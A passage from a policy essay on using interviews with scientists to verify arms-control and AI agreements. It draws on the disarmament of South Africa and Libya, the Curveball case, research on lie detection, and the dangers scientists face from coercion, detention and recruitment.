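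0.5 × 0.9 ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%.

If the agreement offered enough protection that only 10% of honest states would refuse, the same refusal would raise it to 90%. These percentages are invented, but they show why rules on safety, secrecy and the scope of questions also help a verifier interpret a refusal.

The parties should agree on the penalty for refusing an interview before anyone knows whose scientist it will affect. The host state could, for example, have 14 days to produce the person or propose a safer place, narrower questions or a substitute. The verifier would write a list of questions in advance and accept only a substitute who could answer them, so an engineer who knew one project could not replace a manager who had linked several.

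If the two sides had not agreed within 30 days, the penalty would start without a vote and end once the interview took place. The verifier could treat every project the person had worked on as unverified and gain access to his work records and declared workplaces. In an AI agreement, it could also stop approving new training runs by his employer. The penalty should fall on the state or the employer, because freezing a scientist's assets punishes someone who may have had no choice.

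The penalty would need exceptions for illness and death, supported by evidence. If the person attended but declined to answer, the penalty should not apply automatically, because that would give the state a reason to force him to talk. Even a well-designed penalty may lead a state to send a coached witness when it would otherwise have refused the interview.

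## Interviews in South Africa and Libya, where the state had chosen to disarm

South Africa and Libya needed no penalty to make their scientists available, because both governments wanted other states to believe they had given up nuclear weapons. Inspectors who questioned their staff got mostly accurate answers but still missed important facts, mainly on subjects the two governments had kept out of the discussions.

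### Dismantling first, disclosing later

In late 1989 South Africa had six finished nuclear devices and parts of a seventh. On 26 February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk gave the written order to dismantle them. The state arms company, Armscor, melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which had made it. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 10 July 1991, when this work was nearly finished. According to Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee in charge of the work, Armscor returned the last uranium during the night of 5 to 6 September. South Africa's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect ten days later.

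The treaty did not oblige South Africa to explain where the uranium had come from, and South Africa did not volunteer the information. Inspectors arrived in November 1991 and spent 16 months checking the declared stock. In September 1992 they reported no evidence that the declaration was incomplete, although their uranium-235 figures for two enrichment plants contained discrepancies. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that neither South Africa's declaration nor the inspectors' 1992 report mentioned a weapons programme. Staff at the AEC could have answered every question about the stock honestly without revealing that some of it had been inside bombs.

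De Klerk told Parliament about the bombs on 24 March 1993 and invited the IAEA to check his account. He had ordered the programme's documents destroyed a week earlier, and his officials finished the day before the speech, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). Papers that explain how to build a bomb are dangerous to keep, but destroying them meant that inspectors had to ask people about some things they could otherwise have read.

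### One inspector for the bomb designers

A team of about 12 made three main visits between April and August 1993. Most members studied uranium records, while the rest tried to reconstruct the weapons work. Because the IAEA is not supposed to teach its employees how to make nuclear weapons, Kelley, an American weapons engineer and the only IAEA employee with the right security clearance, conducted every interview in which design details might come up (Kelley 2020, *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*). A cleared Russian contractor helped with some of the weapons assessment in June.

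Kelley could not pass on what he learned about the designs, so he gave the IAEA's director general his findings without the details. This protected the secrets but left the agency relying on one person's judgement. The concern about secrecy was real, as Kelley recalls that some people from states without nuclear weapons tried aggressively to get design information during the visits.

The first meetings were tense. Most of the inspectors had come from almost two years in Iraq and expected to hear lies. The South Africans had watched the IAEA destroy buildings and expensive equipment in Iraq and feared the same treatment. Both sides relaxed within a day or two. Almost all the South Africans spoke excellent English, but many of the political documents were in Afrikaans. A Norwegian inspector had to work out the gist of some of them from the language's similarity to Norwegian.

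South Africa barred inspectors in advance from asking about the aircraft and missiles that would have carried the bombs. It also barred questions about foreign suppliers, because the answers might have led to prosecutions for breaking sanctions. Kelley writes that people occasionally broke these rules in private conversation, which a host state should expect when it lets specialists in the same field talk for days.

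### Setting the accounts against the records

The IAEA team compiled its history of the programme from official documents, programme records and interviews with the principal staff. Interviews were most useful for establishing which sites had been involved and what work had been done at each. South Africa provided a list of sites, the inspectors added others they wanted to see, and they eventually visited sites including a disused coal mine where the first device had been temporarily kept.

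Armscor had kept a log book for each completed weapon, recording how and when its staff built it. Inspectors compared these books with brief handwritten lists from the dismantling and with the identification numbers on surviving parts, and found that all three agreed. They also audited the transfers of weapons-grade uranium between the AEC and Armscor, and concluded that Armscor had returned everything the AEC supplied. De Klerk had appointed a retired physicist, Wynand Mouton, to audit the dismantling as it happened. But Kelley says Mouton largely limited his audit to the enriched uranium, and that the disposal of other parts was haphazard.

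On some questions, inspectors had only the staff's word. Staff told them that nobody had recorded how much natural and depleted uranium went into the weapons programme, because both organisations had treated it as ordinary metal. There were also no records of how staff took apart the first device, which South Africa had built for a demonstration. These gaps mattered less than gaps in the enriched uranium records would have, since nobody can make a bomb of this type from natural or depleted uranium alone.

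Even officials who told the truth about the main facts could make the history look smoother than it was. Stumpf wrote in 1995 that after the first Armscor device, in December 1982, others followed at "an orderly pace" that matched the supply of uranium. The IAEA's 1993 chronology shows no further device until August 1987, then four in little more than two years. The IAEA attributed the delay largely to a demanding programme of safety and security tests. Kelley attributes the delay to a serious safety defect that engineers discovered in about 1982, and thinks other histories have ignored or covered up the gap.

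Accounts also differ on when the programme turned from mining explosives to weapons. Stumpf puts the official change at about 1977, while de Klerk and the IAEA put the decision in 1974. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* quotes an American intelligence report that gives the date as 1973. Inspectors could count uranium and date a device from its log book, but had no comparable way to check what ministers had intended twenty years earlier.

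### How the uranium balance came out

The most important question was whether South Africa had kept enough enriched uranium for another bomb. Natural uranium is about 0.71% uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, and an enrichment plant splits it into a product with more of the isotope and waste with less. The plant cannot create or destroy uranium-235, so

uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste + losses.

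If the product and waste together contain less uranium-235 than the plant took in, someone may have taken the difference, but small measuring errors can also make uranium seem to be missing. Suppose a plant uses 100 tonnes of natural uranium, which contains about 710 kg of uranium-235. If operators record the waste as 0.46% uranium-235 when it is really 0.48%, about 20 kg will seem to be missing. The IAEA's usual threshold for a possible bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

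Inspectors had found an apparent discrepancy of this kind at the pilot plant that made South Africa's weapons-grade uranium. They made four more visits, discussed particular periods of operation and shutdown with AEC officials, and examined many thousands of records. Technical reports from the plant described chemical losses specific to its mixture of gases. The discrepancy shrank until the IAEA considered it consistent with normal uncertainty in the data.

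Inspectors also calculated how much the plant could have produced, so they needed to know when it had not been producing. According to Stumpf, a runaway chemical reaction stopped the plant in August 1979, and it did not deliver highly enriched uranium again until July 1981. From June to December 1986 it made fuel for a power station instead. These interruptions add up to about 30 of the 145 months between the first delivery and the plant's closure. An inspector who assumed steady production would have overestimated the output by about a quarter. For seven bombs' worth of uranium, that error would make nearly two more bombs' worth appear to be missing.

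In this case, the plant's staff could explain what had happened and the records could confirm it. In September 1993 the IAEA still had to resolve a discrepancy at a second plant, which it treated as less urgent because that plant was designed to make low-enriched uranium. Kelley (2023) dates the end of this accounting to 1995 in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, citing *Nuclear verification in South Africa* (von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, 1995). Work on some contaminated waste continued until 2012.

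Outsiders can no longer check most of this. The inspectors recommended that South Africa destroy its remaining archive after three months, for the same security reasons as before. The IAEA gave member states no copies of its own notes and photographs, which it kept in Vienna and then lost. Someone found part of the collection in 2008, but a clerk destroyed it the following year. Much of what historians know about the interviews therefore comes from Kelley's memory.

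### The programme that inspectors did not examine

South Africa had also developed chemical and biological weapons. *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons* notes that only the nuclear programme went through international verification. The public learned about the chemical and biological programme mostly from testimony about crimes.

Wouter Basson, an army doctor, had run the programme, called Project Coast. Police arrested him in January 1997 on suspicion of selling drugs and found trunks full of the programme's documents. In 1998 the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed political crimes of the apartheid era, held hearings on Project Coast. Scientists from one of its front companies described putting anthrax into cigarettes and chocolates. Basson resisted testifying because he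 faced prosecution. His trial lasted two and a half years, and in April 2002 the judge acquitted him on every charge.

These witnesses revealed far more about how the state had used its scientists than anyone told the nuclear inspectors. But the prosecutors wanted to establish who had committed which crime. Unlike the IAEA, which tried to account for the uranium, they did not try to work out how much the laboratories had produced and whether staff had destroyed all of it. The threat of prison also gave the man who knew most a reason to say as little as possible.

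### What Libya revealed about A. Q. Khan

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. American and British experts had already visited its laboratories in secret that October and December, and the two governments shared information with the IAEA. The day after the announcement, a Libyan delegation led by Matuq Mohamed Matuq, head of Libya's National Board for Scientific Research, met the IAEA's ElBaradei in Vienna. Inspectors were in Libya before the end of the month.

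Libya's main supplier was a network run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had stolen designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands in the 1970s. He built up a group of mostly European companies to supply Pakistan's programme, and later used the same companies to sell the technology to other countries. Kelley, who also took part in the Libyan inspections, writes that Western intelligence agencies already knew a lot about Libya's dealings with the network but were surprised to learn that Libya also had drawings and instructions for a nuclear weapon.

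Libyan officials told the IAEA that nobody in the country was competent to evaluate the design. Asking more Libyans would have added little if they gave the same answer, so two inspectors with clearances from nuclear-armed states read the documents, worked out what equipment and skills the design required, and searched for them. This was a better use of the documents than confronting witnesses with them, because the inspectors could decide where to look based on what a builder would have needed.

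Inspectors had to leave Libya to check what they learned there about suppliers. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities had diverted the *BBC China*, a ship carrying centrifuge parts from Malaysia to Libya. In September 2004 South African police found 11 containers of parts for a Libyan enrichment plant at an engineering company near Johannesburg. In 1993 Kelley had seen staff at South Africa's former bomb factory making magnets suited to centrifuges, and suspects that this work may have helped Khan's network. The inspectors who established in 1993 that South Africa's weapons programme was over could not establish who its engineers would later supply.

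The origin of the uranium was less clear. Libya had obtained shipments of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, through the network in September 2000 and February 2001, according to the Arms Control Association. Libya could say when the shipments arrived, but a buyer who deals with middlemen may not know who made the goods. A Malaysian police report said that uranium hexafluoride had gone from Pakistan to Libya in 2001, but it attributed this to American and British intelligence officials, so it did not independently confirm what those two governments already believed. The IAEA also had uncorroborated information that the material came from North Korea.

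The IAEA's Board of Governors treated Libya leniently. In a resolution of 10 March 2004, which ElBaradei (2004) forwarded to the UN Security Council, the Board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement but praised it for correcting the breach. The Board reported the breach to the Council "for information purposes only". This leniency gave other governments a reason to come forward. Libya still had to give up its nuclear material, however, while South Africa kept hundreds of kilograms of weapons-grade uranium under inspection.

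### The chemical weapons Libya kept back

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which an international body called the OPCW verifies, in January 2004. It declared nearly 25 tonnes of mustard agent in bulk, several thousand empty bombs designed for chemical agents, and its production plants, according to the OPCW's *Libya Completes Destruction of Its Category 1 Chemical Weapons*. Libya destroyed the bombs within weeks under OPCW supervision. It had also destroyed 54% of the declared agent by February 2011, when its equipment broke down.

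Rebels overthrew the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, later that year. On 1 November the new authorities told the OPCW that they had found what they believed to be more chemical weapons (OPCW 2011). Inspectors visited in January 2012 and confirmed the find, which included undeclared mustard agent and artillery shells made for chemical weapons. All of it was at the Ruwagha depot, where Libya also stored the agent it had declared in 2004. If the material had been there all along, inspectors had visited the depot for years without finding it.

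It is harder to say why Gaddafi's government left these weapons out of its declaration. An OPCW spokesman told reporters in January 2012 that the shells were empty, according to CBS News' *Qaddafi had undeclared chemical weapon stockpile*, but the OPCW later wrote that the newly declared munitions were loaded with mustard agent. Officials could conceivably have overlooked some empty shells, but filled ones look more like a deliberate reserve, since all the munitions Libya declared in 2004 would have needed filling before use. Some of the soldiers who guarded the weapons must have known about them, but they had strong reason to keep quiet while Gaddafi ruled.

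### Willing and resisting states compared

| | South Africa, 1993 | Libya, 2003–2004 | Iraq, 1991–1998 | Iran, 2003–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to people | By invitation, with two subjects excluded | By invitation | Compelled by the Security Council | Mostly refused |
| Privacy | One cleared inspector held all design interviews | No special right to private interviews | Minders often present | No special right to private interviews |
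| Records available | Detailed for enriched uranium, mostly destroyed for weapon design | Weapon drawings and instructions | Hidden, then partly seized or handed over | Mostly from other governments |
| What testimony added | The programme's history, and reasons for gaps in plant records | Details of deliveries from Khan's network | Weak points in the official story, and help in reading documents | Explanations that the IAEA could test |
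| What it missed | The bombs, until 1993, and the chemical and biological programme | The origin of the uranium, and some chemical weapons | The crash programme to build a bomb, until 1995 | How the separate projects fitted together |

Interviews only partly explain the better results in South Africa. The AEC also supplied thousands of plant records, and false answers are hard to maintain when the amounts of uranium-235 have to balance. Libya's chemical declaration shows what can go wrong when a government is equally willing to talk but inspectors have no total to check its answers against.

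The omissions also suggest that a verifier should not assume a state that is open about one kind of weapon is open about others. The verifier could interview the same people again after a change of government, when they may have less to fear. The IAEA returned to South Africa in 2004, ten years after apartheid ended, to interview staff and inspect the equipment again. It found no visible nuclear activity at the sites that could have supported a new programme, but did not formally conclude until 2010 that all of South Africa's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

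## Telling rehearsed or false testimony from true

Psychology experiments give inspectors little reason to trust the opinions they usually form about whether a scientist was lying in an interview. In these experiments, people judge statements that the experimenters already know to be true or false.

### What an interviewer's impression is worth

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 people who judged 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 people with no special training or equipment each judged 16 statements lasting about a minute, half of them lies. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected from tossing a coin. They recognised 61.3% of the true statements but only 47.6% of the lies.

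Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a scientist is lying, and judges people as well as the average participant did. She would call 47.6% of lies and 38.7% of truths lies. If she decides that he is lying, the chance that he really is rises only to

0.1 × 0.476 ÷ (0.1 × 0.476 + 0.9 × 0.387) ≈ 12%.

If she decides that he is truthful, it falls to about 9%. Neither verdict should change what the inspectorate does next.

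Watching the speaker's face doesn't seem to help people tell whether the speaker is lying. People who saw a silent video were right 50.5% of the time, and those who read a transcript did about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker. In direct comparisons, people who had already seen the speaker were slightly more accurate (56%) than people who had not (52%).

Fear probably makes honest people seem less truthful. In silent videos, viewers judged 54% of speakers truthful when the speakers had no special reason to want to be believed, but only 47% when they had one. A scientist who could go to prison has a very strong reason. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) found that people strongly associate seeming incompetent with lying. Inspectors may therefore distrust someone who struggles to remember a date from fifteen years ago.

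The signs of lying that people look for may barely exist. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2022) describes a simulation which assumed that journals slightly favour positive results. Under that assumption, the published evidence looks the same as it would if people could not spot lies from words or behaviour at all.

### Holding evidence back

In 1995 UNSCOM published its calculation of how much growth medium was missing, and Iraq apparently adjusted its next declaration to match it. An interviewer can avoid this mistake by asking for a full account first and revealing the evidence late or a little at a time. A liar who doesn't know what evidence the interviewer has will often deny something it shows, while an honest person usually mentions it unprompted.

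*Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2006) reports an experiment in which 82 police trainees questioned 82 mock suspects. Trainees who had learned to use evidence strategically judged 85.4% of the suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others. If the two groups were the same size, that is 35 correct judgements against 23, out of 41 each. With groups this small, the true benefit could be a good deal smaller or larger.

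Later reviews support the method. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?*, which combines 52 studies of several kinds of consistency, found that liars contradicted outside evidence more than truth-tellers did, by an average of 1.38 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The difference was clearest when interviewers revealed the evidence late or gradually. Oleszkiewicz and Watson (2021), in *A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects*, also found that late and gradual disclosure drew more contradictions from guilty suspects, but they saw signs that small studies had inflated some of the effects.

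Innocent people also contradict evidence, as Brennen and Magnussen point out, so a contradiction is a reason to investigate further. In *Examining the effects of evidence disclosure timing and strength on information inconsistencies* (Polman, Luther and colleagues, 2024), 101 people played suspects guilty of theft. Disclosing the evidence late produced more contradictions but no more new information. A contradiction may be enough for a police officer with a strong case, but a verifier also wants to know where the undeclared laboratory is. Kelly, Parker and colleagues reviewed the literature in *Evidence presentation in suspect interviews* and concluded that presenting evidence is likely to increase resistance.

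Holding evidence back also works less well when the interviewees have the same employer. If the host state questions each scientist after his interview, it learns what the inspectors know and can prepare the next scientist. An inspectorate may therefore get only one chance to use a particular document as a surprise. It could save the document for the person best placed to explain it, or question several people at the same time.

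### Questions nobody rehearsed

People who have agreed on a false story prepare for the questions they expect. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed pairs of people who said they had eaten lunch together. Some pairs were telling the truth and others were lying. The interviewers began with predictable questions, then asked unexpected ones about the restaurant's layout and the order of events, and had each person draw the room. The lying pairs' answers matched less well than the truthful pairs' answers, but only on the unexpected questions. By comparing the answers, especially the drawings, the researchers could classify up to 80% of the pairs correctly.

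Later evidence is less encouraging. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combined studies of people interviewed about a shared story. Liars agreed with one another less than truth-tellers did, by 0.39 standard deviations, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. *Does telling a story in reverse elicit cues to deceit?* reported a failed replication of a related technique, asking people to tell their story backwards.

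Researchers also disagree about how well an interview method works that combines unexpected questions, harder mental tasks and encouragement to say more. One meta-analysis found that training in the method raised accuracy to about 70%. According to Brennen and Magnussen, critics who reanalysed the same data found a much smaller benefit and traced the strongest results to the least reliable data.

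Unexpected questions are most useful when the whole event is invented. Two engineers who claim to have spent a year at a laboratory they never visited may draw its layout differently. But if they really worked there and are lying only about what they were building, both can draw it accurately. In that case, the inspector would do better to ask about the work itself, such as which experiment failed first and what they changed afterwards.

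### Asking for details that can be checked

A liar must either sound vague or give details that an investigator could disprove. An alibi that puts someone on a particular bus is easier to check than one that puts her alone in a kitchen. Brennen and Magnussen report a meta-analysis of 28 comparisons in which truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by about 0.49 standard deviations. Liars did not give more uncheckable details. But most of the studies were too small to be reliable, and the inventors of this method of detecting lies took part in many of those with the largest effects.

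Police and courts in many countries use a different method, criteria-based content analysis. An assessor looks for features that supposedly mark real memories, such as unexpected complications or admitted gaps in memory. The assessor can set the standard to catch most lies or to avoid accusing honest people, but not both. The table uses error rates that Brennen and Magnussen quote from an optimistic estimate of the method's accuracy. For the trained police, it assumes they were equally accurate about lies and truths.

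| Method | Lies it identifies | Truths it calls lies | Chance of a lie after a verdict of "lying", starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| Police trained to hold evidence back | 85% | 15% | 39% |
| Content analysis, set to catch most lies | 95% | 75% | 12% |
| Content analysis, set to avoid false accusations | 9% | 1% | 50% |

Even the trained police are wrong more often than not when they call someone a liar. Accusations based on the strict form of content analysis are more often correct, but the method misses 91% of lies.

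A verifier can check the details in a person's account instead of just counting how many are checkable. Suppose an engineer says that his team used 4,000 chips for 60 days to train a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this model needed about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 4,000 of them would do about 8.3 × 10²⁴ in 60 days, about ten times as many as the model needed. Failed runs, idle chips or other experiments might explain the difference, but the inspector can ask for the records of each without having to judge whether the engineer looked nervous.

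### When the speaker is an expert and the state is his coach

Most of the evidence comes from short experiments in which the liars had little time to prepare. Bond and DePaulo found that planned lies were slightly harder to detect than unplanned ones, by 0.14 standard deviations. But the effect of a few minutes' planning is weak evidence of what months of rehearsal would do. A state can hold practice interviews with other experts playing the inspectors, using questions from earlier interviews as a guide.

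An expert can also keep most of his account true, as Iraq did with the early years of its biological programme. He can talk for several hours about real technical detail and so sound competent and forthcoming.

A state can forge the records on its own territory, including supplier accounts and laboratory access logs that a private liar usually couldn't alter. Iraq forged the documents it offered to explain the growth medium. Checking testimony against a host state's records is therefore a weaker test than checking it against foreign sales records, physical samples or intelligence. An inspector should give little extra weight to a second document from the same ministry.

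These advantages are limited because a rehearsed account must still fit the physics and the quantities, and each extra detail gives a specialist another way to test it. The state must also either coach everyone who might be questioned or keep them from being interviewed. It can't easily correct a scientist during a private interview, although it can send him back the next day to revise his answers. For these reasons, Baker and colleagues think that interviewees who collude may struggle to lie convincingly. None of the experiments described here used trained specialists lying for a government, so nobody knows how often such specialists would fail.

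### Polygraphs and other machines

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating during questioning. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by the US National Academies, found that polygraphs could distinguish lies from truth about a specific incident "well above chance, though well below perfection" when people had not learned how to beat the test. The review concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening government employees for spies.

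They illustrated the problem with 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. If examiners set the polygraph test to catch eight of the spies, 1,606 people fail, and 1,598 of them are innocent. If examiners require stronger evidence to fail someone, only 40 people fail, but eight of the ten spies pass. An inspectorate looking for a small hidden team in a large workforce would face the same choice. It would also face people whose government had trained them on its own polygraphs. Domestic law might be an obstacle too, since the United States bars most private employers from using polygraphs on their staff.

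Software that analyses speech and text has done better than unaided people in some experiments. Brennen and Magnussen cite one program that correctly classified about 70% of video clips from real trials as true or false, and another that correctly classified 69% of people's accounts of their plans. When people could overrule the second program, accuracy fell to chance.

General-purpose AI models have not been consistently better. In *The (In)efficacy of AI Personas in Deception Detection Experiments*, Markowitz and Levine (2025) had AI models judge whether people were lying. In one comparison the models recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths, an overall accuracy of about 53% if half the statements are lies. In other settings they accepted too many lies as true. Newer models may do better, but developers would need to test them on interviews with coached weapons scientists in which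 the true answers are known, and nobody has a large collection of those.

Baker and colleagues say that more reliable lie detection could make interviews much more robust, but they decline to recommend developing it because it could be abused. A government could, for example, use it on every scientist who returned from an interview to find out what they had told the inspectors. Honest witnesses would then lose the protection of a private interview and potential whistleblowers would have more to fear, so even a verifier with the same technology might find fewer people willing to talk.

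### When accounts agree

Independent witnesses usually agree on the main events and differ on details, because they noticed and remembered different things. If five engineers use the same phrases in the same order and leave out the same month, they probably worked from a common script.

Witnesses may use identical phrases for innocent reasons. Colleagues who spent years on a project have told its story to one another many times, and may have written the official history together. Honest people also confer before a frightening interview, particularly if an earlier mistake got somebody into trouble. When witnesses speak through an interpreter, the identical phrases may be the interpreter's.

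Asking someone to repeat their account is a poor test of whether it is true. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* found that liars were about as consistent as truth-tellers, with a difference of only 0.05 standard deviations. A liar can memorise a story and repeat it, whereas an honest person reconstructs events each time and may add or drop details. An inspector who treats every change as a sign of lying will therefore suspect some honest witnesses.

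Asking each person how they know something is useful. If five engineers say a machine was destroyed but four of them learned this from their manager, at most one of the five saw it happen. Shared mistakes can also help, because two people who give the same wrong date probably got it from the same source. The inspector can ask what that source was, and may find an honest but inaccurate report.

### Curveball

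Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence mistakenly counted reports from the same source as separate evidence. Its main source on mobile biological weapons laboratories was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer who had sought asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence questioned him and passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which gave him the code name Curveball and circulated almost 100 technically detailed reports, all based on his account.

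He said he had helped build laboratories on trailers and had seen an accident that killed 12 people. The story fitted an existing suspicion that Iraq had made its biological programme mobile to hide it from inspectors. Germany would not let the CIA question him, and the only American official who met him before the war had doubts about him. Colin Powell nevertheless presented the claims to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003 as an eyewitness account.

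The 2005 report of the American commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, described evidence that analysts could have used to test Curveball's story. He had said that trailers drove in and out of a building at a particular site, but satellite images showed a wall in the way. Analysts explained the wall as a temporary structure or a deliberate deception. After the invasion, investigators learned that he had lost his job in 1995, around the time he claimed to have started work on the trailers. When CIA officers finally questioned him in March 2004, he could not explain the discrepancies. In 2011 he admitted to *The Guardian* that he had lied, saying he wanted to bring down Saddam.

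Meanwhile, Iraqi officials were truthfully denying that they had banned weapons, and hardly anyone in Washington or London believed them. Analysts had better reasons to distrust the officials, who had lied for years, than to trust Curveball. But in both cases they interpreted contrary evidence to fit their existing view of Iraq, taking the wall as a sign of deception and the officials' denials as a sign of coaching.

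### What to take from an interview

Inspectors should use testimony to find facts they can check, not to judge whether the speaker is sincere. Brennen and Magnussen similarly think that in police work, the best guide to a lie is a conflict with other evidence or with the person's own earlier statements. The findings on memory suggest giving more weight to conflicts with other evidence than to conflicts with earlier statements.

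After each interview, the inspectors could write down every important claim, how the interviewee knows it, and what record, place or other person could confirm or refute it. They should give most weight to checks the host state doesn't control. An impression that someone was hiding something can help them decide what to ask next, but they shouldn't cite it in their findings as evidence of a violation.

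A bare denial gives inspectors almost nothing to check. If a researcher says she knows of no secret project, inspectors can ask what she worked on in each of the past twelve months, with whom, and on which machines. Her answers can't prove that no project exists. But if she says she spent March on a declared training run and the run's logs don't record her work, inspectors can question her further about that month.

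## Coercion, recruitment and physical danger to scientists

A detail that inspectors can check is often known to only a few people. An engineer who tells inspectors that somebody kept a training run out of the logs helps them, but if his government learns what the inspectors were told, it will have a short list of suspects.

A scientist's own government may threaten him to keep him quiet. The people who want answers from him may lock him up until he gives them. A foreign government or company may try to recruit him, and his own government may treat him as a traitor even if he declines. A third country may find out what he does and kill him. These dangers need different protections, some of which conflict. For example, guards who keep assassins away from a scientist can also keep inspectors away.

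### Threats from a scientist's own government

Iraqi scientists knew long before inspectors arrived that defying the state could lead to prison and torture. Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear scientist, refused to work on a bomb, and the regime tortured him and kept him in prison from 1979 until he escaped in 1991. Jafar, who later led the enrichment programme, spent well over a year in detention after speaking up for al-Shahristani.

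In February 2003 Colin Powell told the Security Council that Saddam had recently warned scientists of serious consequences for them and their families if they gave inspectors sensitive information. Powell said that scientists had to sign documents accepting death as the penalty for doing so, and that Saddam would treat anyone who agreed to an interview abroad as a spy. Powell's word alone is weak evidence, because the same speech repeated Curveball's inventions, but the claim fits what Blix and an unnamed defector said about intimidation. Scientists also had the example of Hussein Kamel, who died within days of going home.

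In August 2025 Iran hanged Roozbeh Vadi, who had worked at one of its most sensitive nuclear sites, for allegedly giving Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues. The case appears in Avaz's *Iran nakon izraelskih atentata preostale nuklearne naučnike premjestio na sigurne lokacije*, a Bosnian summary of a report in The Telegraph. Outsiders can't tell whether he was guilty. Either way, the execution gave his former colleagues a strong reason to avoid foreigners who ask about their work, including inspectors.

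A government can make such threats in private, and it doesn't need to know who talked. Harack and colleagues note that it could let staff believe that it would find out who talked, or that it would punish everyone who might have. So when a project matters to a state's security, a verifier shouldn't assume that people are free to talk just because nobody complains.

### Detention by people who want answers

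The coalition that invaded Iraq in 2003 could arrest scientists, which the UN inspectors could not. Amir al-Saadi, a scientist who had represented Iraq in its dealings with UNMOVIC, surrendered that April and insisted that Iraq had no banned weapons. He was right, but the Americans were still holding him more than a year later. They detained Rihab Taha and another biologist, Huda Ammash, in May 2003 and released both without charge in December 2005, about nine months after Duelfer said the weapons inquiry had finished with the scientists and officials in custody. The Guardian reported in 2004 that a chemist, Mohammed al-Izmerly, had died in American custody, from a blow to the head according to an Iraqi post-mortem.

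Long detention is unjust to people who have committed no crime, and it produces poor evidence. A prisoner who thinks his release depends on satisfying his interrogators has a reason to describe a weapon that doesn't exist or falsely accuse a colleague. One who truthfully says there is nothing to find may look uncooperative. Scientists elsewhere can also see that al-Saadi gained little by surrendering early and telling the truth.

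A treaty body could put milder pressure on scientists even without the power to imprison them. Inspectors could repeat an interview until the answer changed, or hint that a researcher who refused would lose permission to work on approved training runs. An annual limit on each person's compulsory interview hours would reduce the pressure from repeated interviews. Hints are harder to prevent because they need not be written down.

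### When an interview becomes a job offer

A government that sends a scientist abroad for questioning may not get him back. Harack and colleagues point out that a defector to the verifier's side could reveal every key secret he knows, including secrets unrelated to the agreement. A foreign intelligence service could question him for years, whereas an inspector has a few hours and an agreed list of questions.

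Governments that worry about losing their scientists to another country can point to real cases. Mahdi Obeidi, who had worked on Iraq's centrifuges, gave American investigators the parts and drawings he had buried in his garden, and the CIA moved him and his family to the United States in 2003. Shahram Amiri, an Iranian nuclear scientist, disappeared on a pilgrimage to Saudi Arabia in 2009 and reappeared in the United States. He went home the next year and said the CIA had kidnapped him. American officials said he had come willingly. Iran hanged him in 2016.

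During the June 2025 war, Israel offered rewards and safety to Iranians who informed on secret nuclear work, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War*. An Iranian security officer would now find it hard to believe that a private conversation with a foreigner was only an interview.

AI companies would add to the fear that interviews will be used for recruitment, because they already compete hard for researchers. An Iraqi physicist who defected had few possible employers, whereas a frontier AI researcher could have several offers within a week of an interview. The people best able to question her would probably have worked at these companies and might want to return to them, so a friendly conversation could lead to a job even if no government had planned it.

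If a state sends 500 researchers abroad for interviews each year and 2% of them stay, it loses only ten people. But those with the best offers are the most likely to stay. If all ten are among the 50 people in the country who could lead a frontier project, the state loses a fifth of that group in a year. China already restricts travel by some AI staff, and would probably see interviews abroad as a way around those restrictions.

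A government can prevent these losses by holding the researcher's passport or keeping her family in the country, but then she can't speak freely. If the verifier promises to send everybody back, it may have to return a witness to a government that will punish her for what she said. The agreement should therefore treat a job offer differently from a request for asylum. The parties could forbid their companies and agencies to hire anyone within two years of an interview abroad, and forbid inspectors to join a rival of any company whose staff they have questioned. An interviewee could still ask for asylum, and a neutral country would decide the claim.

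This would remove much of the financial reward for staying, though intelligence services would probably ignore the hiring ban. It would also be hard on a researcher who really was in danger, because she would lose both her home and her best chance of work. The treaty body could pay her an ordinary salary until the two years were over.

### Killings in Iran and Iraq

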